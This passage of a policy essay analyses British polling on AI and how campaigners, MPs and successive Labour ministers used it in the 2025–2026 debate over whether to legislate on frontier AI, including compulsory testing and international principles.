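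The Blair Institute's result is more convincing because the institute would presumably have preferred to find that people saw AI as an economic opportunity, although the result also supported its argument that the government had to work harder to earn trust. ControlAI's results suited its campaign, so the missing question wording matters more in its case. The wording matters most for the exact level of support for measures such as licensing, which none of the other four polls tested. It matters least for the broad finding of distrust, because the Blair Institute's probability sample supports that too.

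### Better or slower

The King's researchers disagreed about what their survey meant. Elena Simperl, director of the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better, and that people wanted these tools and more of them. Bobby Duffy, director of the King's Policy Institute, concluded that the public's instinct was to "move more carefully", with most people putting regulation and protecting jobs ahead of fast adoption.

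The Compass seems to support Duffy, since 65% of its respondents said AI was developing too fast and only 2% said too slowly. But Diffusion.Au also concluded that people are "not asking for less technology", which is close to Simperl's view. The two views conflict less when use and development are considered separately, since a person can rely on a chatbot every day and still think that companies are releasing new models faster than anyone can check them.

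Simperl's claim that people want more AI fits less well with her own university's data. In the April survey, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 24% thought AI was positive for humanity. More people expected to use AI (43%) than not (26%), but people may expect to use a tool because their employer requires it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), from a separate project, reported that 42% deliberately restricted their use of AI.

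She had better evidence for what she said about slowing down. The 66% who favoured close regulation were willing to accept slower development to get it, but did not necessarily want a slowdown for its own sake. Likewise, people who say AI is moving too fast do not necessarily support a particular remedy. Most people would apparently tolerate a slowdown that came with better safeguards. Of these polls, only ControlAI's included a direct question about halting development, and that question covered only superintelligence.

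### AI beside living costs and the NHS

None of these polls measures how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. Asking about AI brings it to respondents' minds. Surveys that ask about the country's problems in general are a better guide to how AI ranks.

The ONS regularly asks adults in Great Britain which issues facing the country are important, and they can choose as many as they like. In the latest results, from 7 October to 1 November 2026, 90% chose the cost of living, 79% the NHS and 71% the economy. Those three have led the list since the ONS began asking the question in October 2022.

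Ipsos asks about 1,000 people each month by phone and lets them answer in their own words, so an issue counts only if it comes to mind. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026), published in November, put immigration and inflation joint first at 37% and the NHS fifth at 17%. AI was not in the top five, or among the eleven issues in Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026), where education and crime were near the bottom at 11%. The NHS scores 79% in one survey and 17% in the other, so an issue can matter to most of the country and still come to mind for only a few. The same may be true of AI on a smaller scale.

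Concern about AI could also be reflected in answers about other issues. The share of people who told the ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Fear of AI may have contributed, given how many people expect it to eliminate jobs, but a weak labour market would have the same effect.

Whether AI changes votes is even less clear. In the Compass survey, only about 44% of people who had voted Labour in 2024 said they would again, and those leaving the party were markedly more worried about AI than those staying. Diffusion.Au wrote in its summary that "AI anxiety is reshaping the electoral map", but acknowledged later in the report that anxiety about AI was not the only cause. Such anxiety may not be a cause at all. Women were more worried about AI than men, and Labour had lost more support among women (21 points) than among men (12 points), but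 the reasons could have nothing to do with technology. A voter who has lost faith in the government over living costs may also doubt that it can control AI.

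## How campaigners, MPs and ministers used the polls

By 2025, people debating AI rules in Britain rarely disputed that the public was wary of the technology, but they disagreed about what to do. Campaigners wanted a law, the Tony Blair Institute wanted the government to win people over, and Starmer's ministers thought early rules would do more harm than good.

### The case for a law

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in March 2025, just after publishing the second wave of its survey with the Alan Turing Institute, that the government's failure to legislate contradicted public opinion. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* quoted Octavia Field Reid, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, as saying that the gap between policy and public expectations could cause a backlash, particularly among minority groups and the people AI had harmed most,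 which would slow adoption.

The survey gave her good evidence that people were uneasy about AI. Two-thirds of respondents said they had encountered harm from AI, most often false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) or deepfakes (58%). Concern about facial recognition in policing was higher among Black people (57%) and Asian people (52%) than in the wider population (39%). But people cannot always tell whether a fraud involved AI, and the answers do not show that worried people had refused to use AI.

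Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute drew a milder conclusion from the same data. She pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan's promise to fund regulators' AI expertise, which she said should foster trust. Someone could accept the survey's findings and still prefer stronger regulators to a new act of Parliament.

In December 2025, Parker argued on the Ada Lovelace Institute's behalf that AI should be "safe before sale", and said the lack of rules was already holding back organisations that wanted to use it. In a study of AI in general practice by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, a large majority saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using it. Many police forces had hesitated to use newer biometric tools, such as facial recognition, without a clear legal framework. Parker added that organisations buying AI could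 not examine the models properly, and that major insurers wanted to exclude AI risks from company policies.

Her examples do not all support the same law. A legal framework for police biometrics would govern one use of AI, which is close to what Kendall meant by acting in specific areas, but it would not require OpenAI or Google to test a new model. "Safe before sale" is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a medicine, because a drug company tests its product for particular conditions, while people may use a chatbot for almost anything. A law would have to define which risks a developer must rule out, and how thoroughly.

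ControlAI campaigned more narrowly, asking MPs and peers to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 had done so. Its main concern is that developers could lose control of superintelligence, so its argument does not depend on whether rules would encourage people to use AI. The polling helped it present that concern as widely shared, but the case for a ban or licensing has to rest on evidence about the technology.

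Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed a broader law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual parliamentarian rather than the government. Such bills seldom pass without ministers' support, and Starmer's ministers did not take this one up. Simon Asplen-Taylor argued in a parliamentary petition, *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, that unresolved questions about data, liability and copyright were bad for both trust and competitiveness. The petition needed 10,000 signatures to get a government response, and at one count it had 36. Most petitions attract few signatures, so the count is poor evidence of public opinion on the bill, but it illustrates how little public pressure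 there was behind it.

### Winning people over

The Blair Institute worried that the same distrust could harm Starmer's growth plans. The Independent's *Starmer’s AI push at risk from public scepticism, think tank warns* reported in September 2025 that the institute wanted ministers to talk about benefits in people's daily lives instead of technical details. The institute also recommended a national AI training programme and public visits to AI laboratories. Jakob Mökander, its director of science and technology policy, said people needed to see that AI would "work for them, not happen to them".

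Over half of the people in the institute's survey had not used AI in the past year, so training could reach many newcomers. The institute found a link between use and trust, but this does not show that training would change newcomers' minds. A visit to a laboratory would do little to reassure people who distrust the companies.

As well as asking for publicity, the institute said ministers had to make AI worthy of trust through robust safety testing. A government could arrange such testing through AISI's voluntary agreements or require it by law, so the institute's argument is compatible with Labour's AI bill.

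A government spokesperson replied to the poll by agreeing that public trust was "critical". The spokesperson pointed to the government's plans for AI training and a "roadmap" for AI assurance, but did not mention a law. When MPs and peers asked about the AI bill that autumn and winter, ministers talked about timing, existing law and gaps in particular areas. They did not need to deny that people were worried, because they could present training and assurance as the answer.

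### The case for waiting

Starmer argued for delaying AI regulation so that officials could test the technology first, and to encourage investment by offering companies "the political stability that business needs".

In September 2025, American technology companies announced £31 billion of spending in Britain alongside a technology agreement between Starmer and Trump, The Independent reported. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of it. But the announcement does not show how much of that money depended on light regulation. Companies also choose sites for data centres by the price of power, the speed of planning decisions and the number of customers nearby. A law requiring a handful of developers to share test results might not have affected their choices much.

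Flexibility was a better reason to wait. A detailed law drafted in 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots, but by late 2026 ministers were preparing for accidents caused by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Parliament could still have passed a short law with general duties to test models and report incidents, and left the technical details to regulations that ministers could update.

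Parker replied that waiting had not brought knowledge or stability, because organisations could not test products whose workings they could not inspect. But she was describing AI companies' customers, while Starmer was mainly talking about the government, which could test some models through AISI.

Polls cannot settle whether a law would have driven investment away, because most respondents have no special knowledge of how companies decide where to invest. They are more useful for finding out whether people would accept losing investment in return for regulation. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, only a minority favoured lighter rules to keep up with other countries.

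### Does regulation build trust, and does trust increase use?

Campaigners, the Blair Institute and the government's spokesperson all treated trust as a condition for adopting AI. Campaigners used this to argue that regulation, which was popular, would also help growth, because rules would create trust and trust would lead more people to use AI. The surveys give only limited support to either claim.

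Most of the evidence that rules create trust comes from people predicting their own reactions. When 72% say laws would make them more comfortable, they are imagining a law that works. A real one might reassure them less, or they might never hear of it. Data protection and equality law already apply to AI, yet distrust is widespread. There are two better tests, which the British surveys behind these arguments did not use. Researchers could track trust before and after a new law came into force, and compare the change with that in a similar country without one. They could also tell a random half of a sample about the rules that apply to an AI product, and see whether more people in that half chose to use it than in the other.

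The second step fits recent experience poorly, because use of AI has grown alongside worry about it. Distrust did not stop adoption but may have slowed it, since many people deliberately limit their use. Distrust probably matters most where people have a choice, because it is easier to avoid trying a chatbot at home than to refuse software that an employer has installed.

The examples of doctors and police forces are more persuasive. A GP who does not know who is liable for an AI system's mistakes has a good reason not to use it, however much patients trust the technology, and clear rules could remove that obstacle directly. The evidence from general practice is only what people said was holding them back. Police forces did hold off, which is closer to evidence of behaviour, though cost and public opposition may have contributed. The campaigners' economic argument is therefore stronger for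 organisations that need legal certainty than for consumers who need reassurance.

### Burnham's first months

The government's language changed within two months of Burnham taking office. In December 2025, Narayan answered calls for a law by saying AI was already regulated. In September 2026, a government spokesperson said ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later, Narayan (2026), by then AI minister with a seat in cabinet, wrote to Liam Byrne, Labour chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

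The change had limits. That September, Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. At Labour's conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quoted John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, but that risk is not a ban. A ban on building superintelligence in Britain also would not protect people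 from a system built elsewhere.

On 12 October, Narayan announced measures that relied mainly on the government's own expertise. Narayan told MPs that officials had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments and other public bodies in two pilots, and would now extend the work (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government would also plan its response to serious incidents involving AI agents, and explore hardware that could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their systems. It was considering amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, so that operators of essential services would report near misses involving AI.

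In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the public was "right to expect" the government to take AI's risks seriously, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He used the factory inspectorate of 1833 to explain why law was not enough, saying that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison also helps his critics, because Parliament created the inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter factories, whereas AISI still needs a developer's permission to examine a model.

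Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported on 24 October that the government had proposed a new clause for the cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If her reading is right, ministers were seeking some of the powers that campaigners wanted. But when the government described the bill on 30 November, it mentioned data centres, IT providers and the reporting of attacks, but not powers over AI developers.

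### Ten gaps in the law

MPs on the business committee wanted more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release. It also did not guarantee that companies would disclose incidents, or act when AISI's view of a risk differed from their own. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, listed ten gaps:

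- no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models anyone can download
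- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Several of these match measures that people had supported in surveys, including compulsory testing, legal liability and the power to stop harmful products. Public opinion is a weaker guide to the more technical items, such as how a company should contain an unreleased model.

The committee recommended a combination of targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It justified this partly on economic grounds, citing OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The committee said AI would not spread through the economy if people did not trust it. The OECD estimated the gains from AI, not the effect of regulation on them, so its figures do not show that filling the ten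 gaps would make Britain richer. The committee's point about the limits of voluntary cooperation does not depend on that economic claim.

### International guardrails

Burnham responded to the growing concern on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

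Burnham proposed four principles: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted other countries to agree on these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. He would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but did not announce a law to require either.

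Starmer had mostly treated public anxiety as something that benefits and training would ease. Burnham accepted that some of that anxiety was justified, and that companies should have to answer to outsiders. Byrne welcomed the principles as close to his committee's own, then asked whether the laboratories would accept them. He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI. Burnham said he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried enough to want governments to intervene.

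### Reynolds and the risk of losing access

The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, added to the pressure on 5 December by calling for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She compared this with safety checks in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that in her speech she contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with AISI's £80 million budget.

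The next day, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds ruled out making such testing a legal duty. He argued in a BBC interview that a British law could cost the country access to frontier models, nearly all of which come from the United States and China. He said that would be counterproductive and that no country could solve the problem alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported his view that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

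Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, reported that Reynolds also said the government understood people's demand for "emotionally satisfying, very very clear, distinct steps", but he believed its approach was the right one. His description fits a general wish for action better than it fits support for compulsory testing, a specific measure that MI6's chief had recommended in substance a day earlier.

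Reynolds's warning covers two kinds of access. British businesses could lose products if developers chose not to sell them under British rules, and AISI could lose its chance to study models before release. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials feared a new regulator might have this second effect. The second risk is easier to believe because AISI depends on goodwill. Narayan had told MPs in October that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and Washington to keep its access. That episode also supports the committee's argument, since a country with a legal right to test models would not have to negotiate for permission each time.

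A general withdrawal of products seems less likely. The European Union has much broader AI rules, and American developers still sell there, although some have delayed particular products. But Britain is a smaller market, so companies would have less to lose by leaving it. The public might tolerate some loss, since few people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll objected to favouring British AI companies over more powerful foreign products. That question was about industrial policy, though, and people may feel differently once a tool they use at work disappears.

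The government's preference for an international agreement follows from Reynolds's reasoning, because developers could not avoid rules that all their main markets shared. That preference also makes British protections depend on the United States and China. Business Quarter noted that Burnham had kept open the possibility of acting at home before negotiations finished, so Reynolds's refusal did not rule out a law permanently.

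Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reported. He was right that a country can regulate the sale of products made elsewhere, as Britain already does with imported cars and medicines. But such a law would do little about models downloaded from abroad, or about accidents in a foreign laboratory before anything goes on sale. Developers could also stay out of the British market, which was the risk Reynolds had raised.
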